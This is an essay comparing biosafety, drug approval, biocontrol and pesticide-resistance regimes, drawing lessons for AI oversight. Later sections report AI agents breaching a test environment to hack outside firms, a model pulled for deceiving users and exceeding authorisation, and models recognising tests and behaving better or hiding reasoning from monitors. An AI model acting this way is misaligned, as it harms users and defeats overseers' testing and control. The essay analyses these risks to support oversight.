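Laboratories that handle natural pathogens have a worse containment record than recombinant DNA research. A feature in the medical journal BMJ, included in a reading list in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, describes laboratory leaks as "not uncommon". In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox after working in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. In 2004 researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS after staff moved virus they wrongly thought inactive into an ordinary laboratory, and the disease spread to people outside. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease reached English farms from a research and vaccine site at Pirbright, where investigators found faulty drains.

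These cases show how material can get past an expensive barrier, either because someone is mistaken about what is in a tube or because a pipe has been neglected. Berg and colleagues had told investigators to test weakened hosts rigorously before relying on them, and the Beijing case supports that rule. The cases can't be used to calculate a rate of escape, because that would require the number of laboratories, the hours they worked and a full count of leaks, and laboratories have little incentive to publicise small leaks.

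In 1976, the NIH prohibited the deliberate release of engineered organisms, but containment doesn't suit some newer ones because they have to leave the laboratory to be useful. For the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, Greenfieldboyce (2025) spoke to a researcher about engineered bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks.

### Making viruses more dangerous on purpose

Gain-of-function research alters a germ so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines. The best-known experiments made a bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, and critics saw this as creating the pandemic strain that people feared. From October 2014 to December 2017 the US government withheld new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It then replaced the pause with case-by-case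 review, which only a handful of projects went through. The small number could mean that scientists had stopped proposing dangerous work or that funders seldom recognised it.

An executive order suspended such funding again in May 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, set permanent rules but keeps the suspension in force until funding agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only has the potential for such an outcome can still be funded after a review.

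The scientist must first attest in writing whether her proposal falls into either class. If it may, she and a committee of at least five members at her institution weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they also write a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited class. A single national review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to send the agency a recommendation. If a project later seems to have crossed the line, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

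This deals with part of the ambiguity in the earlier record. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose applicants attested that they posed no such risk, and a false attestation can lead to the loss of federal funding for up to five years. The new rules also suit an open-ended process better than a list of named germs would, because they cover germs nobody has thought of yet. Wain-Hobson, a regular critic of risky virology, praises them for this reason in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

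However, the policy's breadth has drawbacks. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out that institutions must now distinguish a "substantial risk" from mere potential without a simple list of pathogens to consult. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology raises a more fundamental objection in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warning that closing down whole categories of research will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Nobody has yet shown how many useful or dangerous experiments the rules will stop.

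The government still controls this research mainly through federal funding. Institutions that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but the government only strongly encourages those that take none to follow the rules. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the government admits it would need further legislation to stop all such research by American organisations. NIH also lacked authority over institutions without federal funding in 1976, before a large biotechnology industry had developed among them.

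### One defector is enough

In April 2015, prominent biologists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on genetic changes that would pass to future generations (Hurlbut, *Limits of Responsibility*, 2015). An international summit later that year adopted principles that its organisers expected scientists to follow. In 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited human embryos with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that a woman had given birth to twin girls as a result (Distillations, *The CRISPR Babies*, 2025). The Chinese government closed his laboratory, cancelled his funding and put him in prison. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the tool, says in the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility of Bioscientists* that this response made clear that others should not follow him. The punishment may well have deterred imitators, but it was imposed only after the twins were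 born.

A consensus of this kind becomes harder to keep as more people acquire the ability to break it. Suppose that each of $n$ capable laboratories has a 1 percent chance (again invented) of defecting in a given year. The chance that at least one defects is

$$1-0.99^n,$$

or about 10 percent for ten laboratories and 95 percent for three hundred. Techniques also improve while the consensus stands. Dattaro (2026), in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, describes American scientists who edited embryos with a more precise method, though not for use in pregnancies.

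A more recent halt, on creating mirror life, has held so far. Mirror organisms would be made of mirror images of natural molecules, so immune systems and antibiotics might not work against them. In December 2024 scientists urged their own field never to create them. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US grant for that research. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives five reasons why the halt held: the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had come in, the research community was small, no state had committed itself to creating mirror life first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

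The newspaper suggests that without all five together, some scientists might still be pursuing mirror life, but one case can't establish that. The biologists at Asilomar disagreed about how great the risks were, but their halt still held. The halt on mirror life has also gained the kind of support that the recombinant DNA halt had, because the US policy of July 2026 counts creating a mirror organism among the dangerous outcomes. In both cases, a funder issued a rule within two years of the scientists' appeal.

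### Asilomar and the calls to slow AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

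In 1974, biologists named particular experiments, stopped doing them and asked everyone else to stop too. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the AI employees asked for the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". Their letter may be a useful step, but it isn't a moratorium. It is closer to the biologists' other request, that NIH appoint a committee to work out guidelines.

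Some company heads went further in September, when Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) describes this as a reversal, with technology magnates now giving the warnings that scientists used to give. This slightly overstates the contrast, because in both cases the people giving the warning were also doing the work. A chief executive has more power to stop the work than a professor who signs a letter. The two groups differ in how much they would lose by stopping.

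Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. As a warning, the article cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. A biologist who waited seven months in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival who didn't, which mattered to her career but did not threaten to ruin her employer.

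Frontier AI meets one of the conditions that helped the biologists, because only a few organisations can do the most advanced work. But it has no common funder that could withhold money from a company that ignored a slowdown. A government could try withholding specialised chips instead, but President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears falling behind China. There is also no agreed condition for ending an AI slowdown. The biologists could resume work once they had adequate barriers, and at Asilomar they found that they could build some.

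The graded rules may be easier to copy than the halt. A company could assign each test of a model to a level of isolation, and refuse to run a more capable model until someone had tried hard to break that isolation and failed. OpenAI's test environment did not meet this standard in July, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face also hacked into a second firm, Modal Labs, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. But better isolation would help only while a model is being tested. A company that sells an AI agent to work on the open internet can no longer rely on isolation, much like the researchers who want to put bacteria into concrete.

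## Proof of safety before release: medicines, living organisms and safety cases

Medicines can't be contained, because they have to enter people's bodies to work. Governments therefore make companies show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this requirement, and it is the model for calls for "an FDA for AI". Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and killed about 100 people. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States.

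### From twenty volunteers to the market

Drug approval relies on tests that increase exposure to a new product in stages, with a decision at each stage on whether to continue. The company first tests the drug in animals and sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to object before human trials begin. An ethics committee must also approve each trial.

| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people |
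| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers |
| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to work in patients, and what are the short-term side effects? | Up to several hundred |
| Phase 3 | Does it do better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Several hundred to about 3,000 |
| Phase 4, after approval | What happens in wider and longer use? | Thousands |

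The company runs and pays for the trials and usually decides whether to take a drug to the next phase, but the FDA can order a halt at any point. In many large trials, outside experts review the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early. After phase 3, FDA staff examine the data and decide whether the company may sell the drug. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the agency's traditional standard as at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, though faster routes often allow fewer and shorter ones.

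A London trial in 2006 shows why the first step is so small. Six healthy men received an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. Within a day all six were critically ill with failing organs. They survived, and no one else was harmed. Fewer men could have been harmed if the doctors had not dosed all six within a couple of hours. European regulators have since advised companies to wait after dosing the first volunteer.

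### Three thousand patients and a million users

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. The upper limit on the failure rate of institutions with a perfect record applies to patients too. If none of $n$ patients has the side effect, the highest rate that remains plausible has a simple form when $n$ is large:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 3,000 patients has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which means 1,000 cases once a million people take the drug. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a trial of 1,000 patients finds no cases of a reaction, there could still be 3,000 cases in a million, and a six-month trial can't detect harm that takes a year to appear.

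The rule also depends on someone recognising the harm. Heart attacks are common in elderly patients, so one caused by a drug does not stand out the way a rare kind of liver failure does. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before a long trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, mostly after 18 months of use.

For this reason the FDA keeps gathering evidence after approval. It can require further studies, add warnings to the label or press a company to withdraw a drug. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, the agency approved 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products) between 2009 and 2012, and 97 of them came with at least one requirement for further study.

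To measure how much the trials before approval miss, Nicholas Downing and colleagues took all 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32 percent had a later safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or an official safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to Fricker's report for the cancer news service ecancer.

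The one-third figure is less alarming than it sounds, because only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. In most cases doctors kept prescribing the drug with better information. Events were more common among drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated route or shortly before a review deadline. This could mean that haste led the FDA to miss problems, although drugs on the accelerated route also treat different diseases.

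*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 percent, had a later safety action. This is much higher than Downing's 32 percent, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 69 percent includes ordinary additions to the warnings on a label. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

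Testing also leads to some deaths, because patients die while a useful drug is still in trials or under review. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the yearly number of new drugs in the United States had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. Fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too, so the law was probably not the only cause. Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe took away at most about 56,000. These estimates are a good argument for reviewing the evidence faster, but they don't show that a regulator could safely require less of it.

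### Organisms that nobody can recall

Most of the evidence about an organism that breeds and spreads has to come before release, because no one can withdraw it afterwards the way a company can withdraw a tablet. The sugar growers who brought cane toads to Queensland, for example, had no way to withdraw them.

Biologists who control weeds have had the most practice at testing living organisms before release. They look for an insect or fungus that attacks the weed in its native range and bring it into quarantine for host-specificity testing, in which they offer it other plants, usually starting with the weed's close relatives. If the insect can feed and reproduce on a plant people value, regulators may refuse to allow its release.

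*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) divides the history of choosing test plants into three periods. Until 1960, researchers either did no testing or mainly checked that an insect would leave crops alone. From 1961 to 1990, they tested more relatives of the weed, but usually ones from the weed's native region. From about 1990, they increasingly included plants native to the place of release. This change matters because an insect that is safe for crops can still harm native plants. Americans released a weevil against imported thistles in 1969 after tests had shown it to be safe for crops, and it went on to attack native thistles.

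Hinz and colleagues counted 457 species that people had deliberately released against weeds by 2008, of which 60 (13.1 percent) attacked some other plant in the field. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, found a far lower rate, 4 of 512 species (0.8 percent), because they counted only harm to whole plant populations. Two of those four had not been deliberately introduced where they did the damage. One of these two was the cactus moth, which people released in the Caribbean and which later turned up in Florida.

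These figures may understate the risk. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes never followed up their releases properly, though they doubt that many serious cases were missed. The totals also include insects that died out before they could do harm. In New Zealand, about 36 percent failed to establish themselves. If the failure rate were the same everywhere, the rates among the survivors would be about 1.2 percent for serious harm and 20 percent for any attack. Both reviews also come from researchers whose field depends on permission to release insects.

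Still, the record seems to have improved. The share of species that attacked other plants fell from 18.2 percent in the earliest period to 9.9 percent in the latest. That decline falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and newer releases have had less time to attack other plants. The statistical evidence is stronger for a fall in lasting attacks, in which the insect can live on the other plant indefinitely.

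About half of the attacks were predictable from what people knew before the release. Of the rest, 93.5 percent involved plants that nobody had tested, and in only four cases did an insect attack a plant that tests had cleared. The tests were usually right about the plants they covered. Weed researchers also had a good rule for choosing more plants to test, since three-quarters of the attacks were on plants from the weed's own family. Nobody has an equally good rule for identifying which failures of an AI model are related to the ones already found.

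Stricter testing can also keep out organisms that would have done good. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, reviews five insects that successfully controlled weeds in the United States. The original tests had either accurately predicted or overstated the risks to other plants, yet regulators would probably not approve any of the five today. Refusing an insect leaves the weed spreading when the insect might have controlled it. EPPO, the European and Mediterranean plant protection organisation, cites a review in which about two-thirds of the weeds targeted with biological control were controlled to some degree.

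Havens and colleagues nonetheless concluded in 2019 that people should use biological control less often and regulate it better. Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019) replied in *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)* that the original paper's examples of harm all came from early programmes. That is a fair answer about testing standards, but it does not undo the harm to native thistles.

### Gene drives

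A gene drive makes the problem of irreversible release more severe. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring, but a drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of them inherit it. Let $p_t$ be the share of ordinary copies of the gene in generation $t$. With a perfect drive, random mating and no cost to the animal's health,

$$p_{t+1}=p_t^2.$$

If the drive starts at 1 percent, then $p_0=0.99$, and after nine generations the ordinary copies fall to $0.99^{512}$, or about 0.6 percent. Mosquitoes can go through nine generations in less than a year. Real drives would spread less effectively, because mosquitoes can evolve resistance and do not mix perfectly across a continent.

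Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The World Health Organization's guidance for genetically modified mosquitoes sets out a pathway much like the one for drugs, from the laboratory to large cages, then small open releases, then wide use with monitoring. But a strong drive may spread beyond a small open release. Developers can partly address this by first releasing modified mosquitoes without a drive, whose altered genes should die out. This tests how the insects survive and how a village responds, but not how the drive spreads.

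Target Malaria, a research consortium with funding from the Gates Foundation, took this route in Burkina Faso. It released sterile male mosquitoes in 2019 and a second kind of modified male in August 2025, both without a gene drive. Days after the second release, the military government ordered the project to stop all work in the country and destroy its samples, although national regulators had approved the release. Local campaigners had opposed it, but there was no known harm from the mosquitoes. The government could still stop the project because nothing self-spreading had been released. The case also shows that a developer can complete each technical step and still lack political consent for the next one.

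### The operator's argument

No one can run a randomised trial of a large, one-of-a-kind system such as an oil platform. Some regulators instead ask the operator for a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Britain adopted this approach offshore after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on that North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the system of work permits had broken down and that government inspection had been superficial. In 1992, on his recommendation, Britain began requiring each operator to submit a safety case, which the Health and Safety Executive had to accept before the platform could operate.

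A safety case breaks a general claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. An operator might claim that the crew could survive a major fire because everyone can reach a shelter within a few minutes and the shelter will withstand the fire until rescue comes. The operator would support these claims with timed drills and fire tests. The regulator can then challenge a particular step in the argument. There has been no platform disaster on that scale in British waters since, but such disasters are rare enough that this is weak evidence for the method.

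The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the plane's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as paperwork.

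Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety cases encourage bias because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who know the equipment write them, and focus them on its main risks. Other defenders ask the writers to list the ways their argument could fail and to have an independent reviewer attack it, which makes Leveson's advice part of the case. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if the reviewer has enough time to examine the case and enough authority to reject it.

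### An FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubted that a simple version of drug-style approval would fit AI, because the product is hard to define and nobody knows the full range of harms to test for. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws on their work but argues that governments should seriously consider approval for frontier models, after some preparatory steps. It also notes that the FDA had by then approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. These devices usually have one stated purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, which a trial can test, but general models are not limited in this way.

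In the United States, government review of AI models before release remains voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and the final text rules out any mandatory licence. By comparison, the median FDA review in Downing's study took 311 days, according to Fricker, and followed years of trials. A month before the order, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

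Several company heads want more than the executive order requires. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the government test frontier models and block those that fail, according to Turan (2026), *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. OpenAI also called for mandatory testing. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that mandatory testing would favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper rivals. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a 30-day assessment that would be voluntary at first, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*.

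The bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress in October is much weaker than drug approval on the burden of proof. A drug is illegal to sell until its maker shows that it is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, companies would have to test their models but could release a model unless the government showed that it posed an imminent danger. The danger would have to threaten to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over \$1 billion in damage, as The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that officials could not suspend the model themselves and would have to ask a federal judge.

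Requiring a judge makes it harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes. But there is usually little early evidence about a new model, which helps whichever side does not have the burden of proof. A company that had run 3,000 tests without a failure could not show that its model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and the government could not show that the model is about to cause a disaster. The FDA would withhold approval in that situation, whereas Anthropic's bill would allow the release.

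### Models that recognise a test

A drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Shown one of each, the best model would have identified the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with a human benchmark of 92 percent. The study did not show that recognising a test changed the models' behaviour.

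A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model behaves well in all of $n$ tests, but recognises a fraction $d$ of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other tests say anything about ordinary use, so the rule of three becomes

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n(1-d)}.$$

With 3,000 tests and $d=0.9$, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A developer may not know $d$. If the model recognises every test, a perfect score sets no limit.

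Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

The nearest equivalent to a road test for AI is to watch a model in limited real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a trial of a model for long tasks. Employees ran into failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. Staged testing worked here much as it does for drugs, and it relied on the company's ability to switch the model off.

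A failed safety test is informative even if the model might have recognised that it was being tested. A pass is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what users had authorised.

Approval also becomes outdated when a company retrains a model or connects it to new tools. OpenAI has committed under European Union rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report when further training changes a model's capabilities or a new connection increases the risk. These commitments are sensible, but they rely on the company to notice such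 changes.

### Safety cases before training continues

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that both companies and governments use safety cases for AI. An AI model can do damage before release, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed, so a case written just before launch may come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities emerge at each level, which makes the cases hard to write as rigorously as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

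OpenAI's proposal covers how to train, contain and monitor a model, but not how the model is used after training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set a level of recognition that would block further progress. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model. Otherwise it could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and monitors would lose one of their best ways to detect that it recognises a test.

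According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The process would also include dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine the run has gone wrong and explain how. This partly answers Leveson, though everyone involved works for a company that wants the run to continue.

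In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about arguments that list risks and deal with them one by one. The weed researchers took that approach, and so missed the plants they had not tested. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when something stops it.

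OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. The stages resemble those of a drug trial, but the company makes the decision at each one, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that every company should have to show adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step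 reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Drug companies also produce the data on their own products, but the FDA can inspect the trial sites and refuse approval.

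## Rules that are revised as the process adapts: crop pests, wildlife and planned review

An approval can go out of date even when the product stays the same, because the product's surroundings may change in response to it. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved maize and cotton plants that carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The plants make proteins that kill certain caterpillars and beetle larvae but don't harm people. Any insects resistant to these proteins survive to breed. Tabashnik (2025) notes in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* that modelling in 1997 predicted resistance in as few as three years.

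The EPA therefore approved Bt crops on the condition that they had a refuge of ordinary plants nearby, on which susceptible insects could survive. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* describes the goal as delaying resistance for as long as possible, since preventing it altogether may be impossible.

### One insect in a million

Suppose that resistance depends on one gene, that each insect carries two copies of it, and that a share $q$ of all copies in the population are the resistant version. If $q=0.001$ and the insects mate at random, one insect in a million ($q^2$) carries two resistant copies, and about one in 500 carries one. This value of $q$ is plausible, since *Landscape configurations of refuge areas that delay the evolution of resistance* cites frequencies of 0.01 to 0.1 percent for the resistant version in two moth species before Bt crops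 arrived.

The plants are supposed to produce a high dose, which means at least 25 times the toxin needed to kill a susceptible insect, or enough to kill 99.99 percent of them. That dose also kills insects with only one copy of the resistance gene. Out of 100 million larvae in a region planted entirely with Bt crops, only about 100 would survive. They could mate only with one another, so all their offspring would be resistant. If 5 percent of the region is refuge, about 95 resistant insects survive on the Bt crop and about 5 million mostly susceptible ones survive on the ordinary plants. Nearly every resistant insect then mates with a susceptible one, and the Bt crop kills their offspring because they carry only one copy of the gene.

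More generally, let $R$ be the refuge's share of the land and $h$ the share of one-copy insects that survive on the Bt crop. A one-copy insect then survives with probability $v=R+(1-R)h$, and in the next generation the resistant version has the frequency

$$q'=\frac{q^2+q(1-q)v}{q^2+2q(1-q)v+(1-q)^2R}.$$

With a 5 percent refuge and a perfect high dose ($h=0$), $q$ rises from 0.001 to only 0.00102 in one generation, and most insects are resistant only after nearly sixty generations. If half of the one-copy insects survive ($h=0.5$), $q$ rises tenfold in a single generation and most insects are resistant after five. Expanding the refuge to half the land limits the first-generation rise to 50 percent at the same weak dose.

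The calculation assumes that resistance starts out rare, that insects from the refuge and the Bt field mix freely, and that farmers plant the refuge. It leaves out the helpful fact that resistant insects often do worse than others on ordinary plants.

The EPA varies the size of the refuge with the risk of resistance. Maize with one toxin against caterpillars needs a 20 percent refuge in the Corn Belt and 50 percent in cotton regions, where one of the pests feeds on both crops. A "pyramid", a plant with two or more toxins against the same pest, needs only 5 or 20 percent, because an insect that resists one toxin should die from another. The seed companies must monitor pests for resistance every year and act if they find it.

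### Same moth, different refuges

Tabashnik and his colleagues have tracked the results worldwide, counting one pest's response to one toxin in one country as a case. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) reports practical resistance, which reduces the crop's protection in the field, in 26 of 73 cases by 2020, up from 3 in 2005. Another 17 cases showed early warnings of resistance, and 30 showed no loss of susceptibility. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) puts the number of cases with practical resistance at 31 or more.

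An earlier review, summarised by Genetic Literacy Project (2017), found that resistance took just over five years on average to develop. That average covers only the 16 cases in which the crop had already failed, so it understates how long a Bt crop usually lasts. The worldwide count also doesn't show how much the refuges contributed. Better evidence comes from places where the same insect was exposed to the same toxins under different conditions.

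*Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes such a comparison for the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae eat cotton seeds.

| Country | Refuge rule | What farmers planted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (Arizona, 1996 to 2005) | Required | Over 25 percent ordinary cotton, with most growers complying | No resistance |
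| India | At least 20 percent required | Very little ordinary cotton | Resistance to one toxin by 2008, and widespread resistance to a two-toxin crop by 2015 |
| China (Yangtze valley) | None | About 13 percent ordinary cotton in 2007 to 2009, more after 2010 | Resistance began to rise, then fell again |

In 2006 the EPA let Arizona's farmers stop planting refuges as part of a campaign to eradicate the pink bollworm moth. Over the next nine years, aircraft and crews released 11.4 billion sterile moths, so that any resistant survivor would probably mate without producing offspring. Inspectors checked 86,413 cotton bolls between 2010 and 2018 and found no larvae, and in 2018 the government declared the moth eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas. By contrast, *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops* describes farmers in one Indian district who suffered massive losses to pink bollworm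 despite growing cotton meant to kill it.

Fabrick and colleagues infer that management explains the difference, rather than Indian moths having more resistance genes to draw on. Indian moths might have had more because the species probably originated in or near India, but when scientists bred resistant moths from American and Chinese stock in the laboratory, they found mutations in the same genes as in India's fields.

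The comparison is stronger evidence for refuges than for the rules requiring them. Arizona required a refuge of only 5 percent, according to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*, and farmers planted several times that much ordinary cotton. India required refuges, but farmers planted hardly any. China had no such rule, but its farmers turned to second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and ordinary cotton, which was cheaper and gave higher yields. About a quarter of the plants grown from this seed lack the toxin, so millions of smallholders planted a refuge anyway.

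Cotton bollworms are a rougher comparison because Australia and the United States have different species. Neither country's cotton produced a high dose of toxin for them. Australia started with 70 percent refuge and replaced its one-toxin cotton with two-toxin cotton all at once, and Tabashnik reports that its bollworms remained susceptible. The American minimum refuge was 4 percent, and growers planted both kinds of cotton side by side for eight years. This gave the insects a chance to overcome the toxins one at a time, and they now resist both.

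### A beetle that stayed near home

Nearly every assumption behind the refuge strategy failed for the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* (Gassmann, 2021) reports that no Bt maize delivers a high dose against it. Adults move only about 40 metres a day and females often mate close to where they emerge, so beetles from a separate refuge seldom reach those that survive on Bt maize. The resistance genes weren't rare either. One analysis of laboratory experiments estimated their starting frequency at 5 to 20 percent. At 10 percent, one beetle in a hundred carries two copies, ten thousand times as many as in the example above.

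Farmers began planting Bt maize against rootworm in 2003, and Gassmann and his colleagues documented resistance in Iowa fields in 2009. Companies responded with pyramids, which are plants that produce more than one toxin against the same pest. But resistance to some of the toxins had already spread, so in many places only one toxin was still effective. Some rootworm populations now resist every Bt toxin sold to control them.

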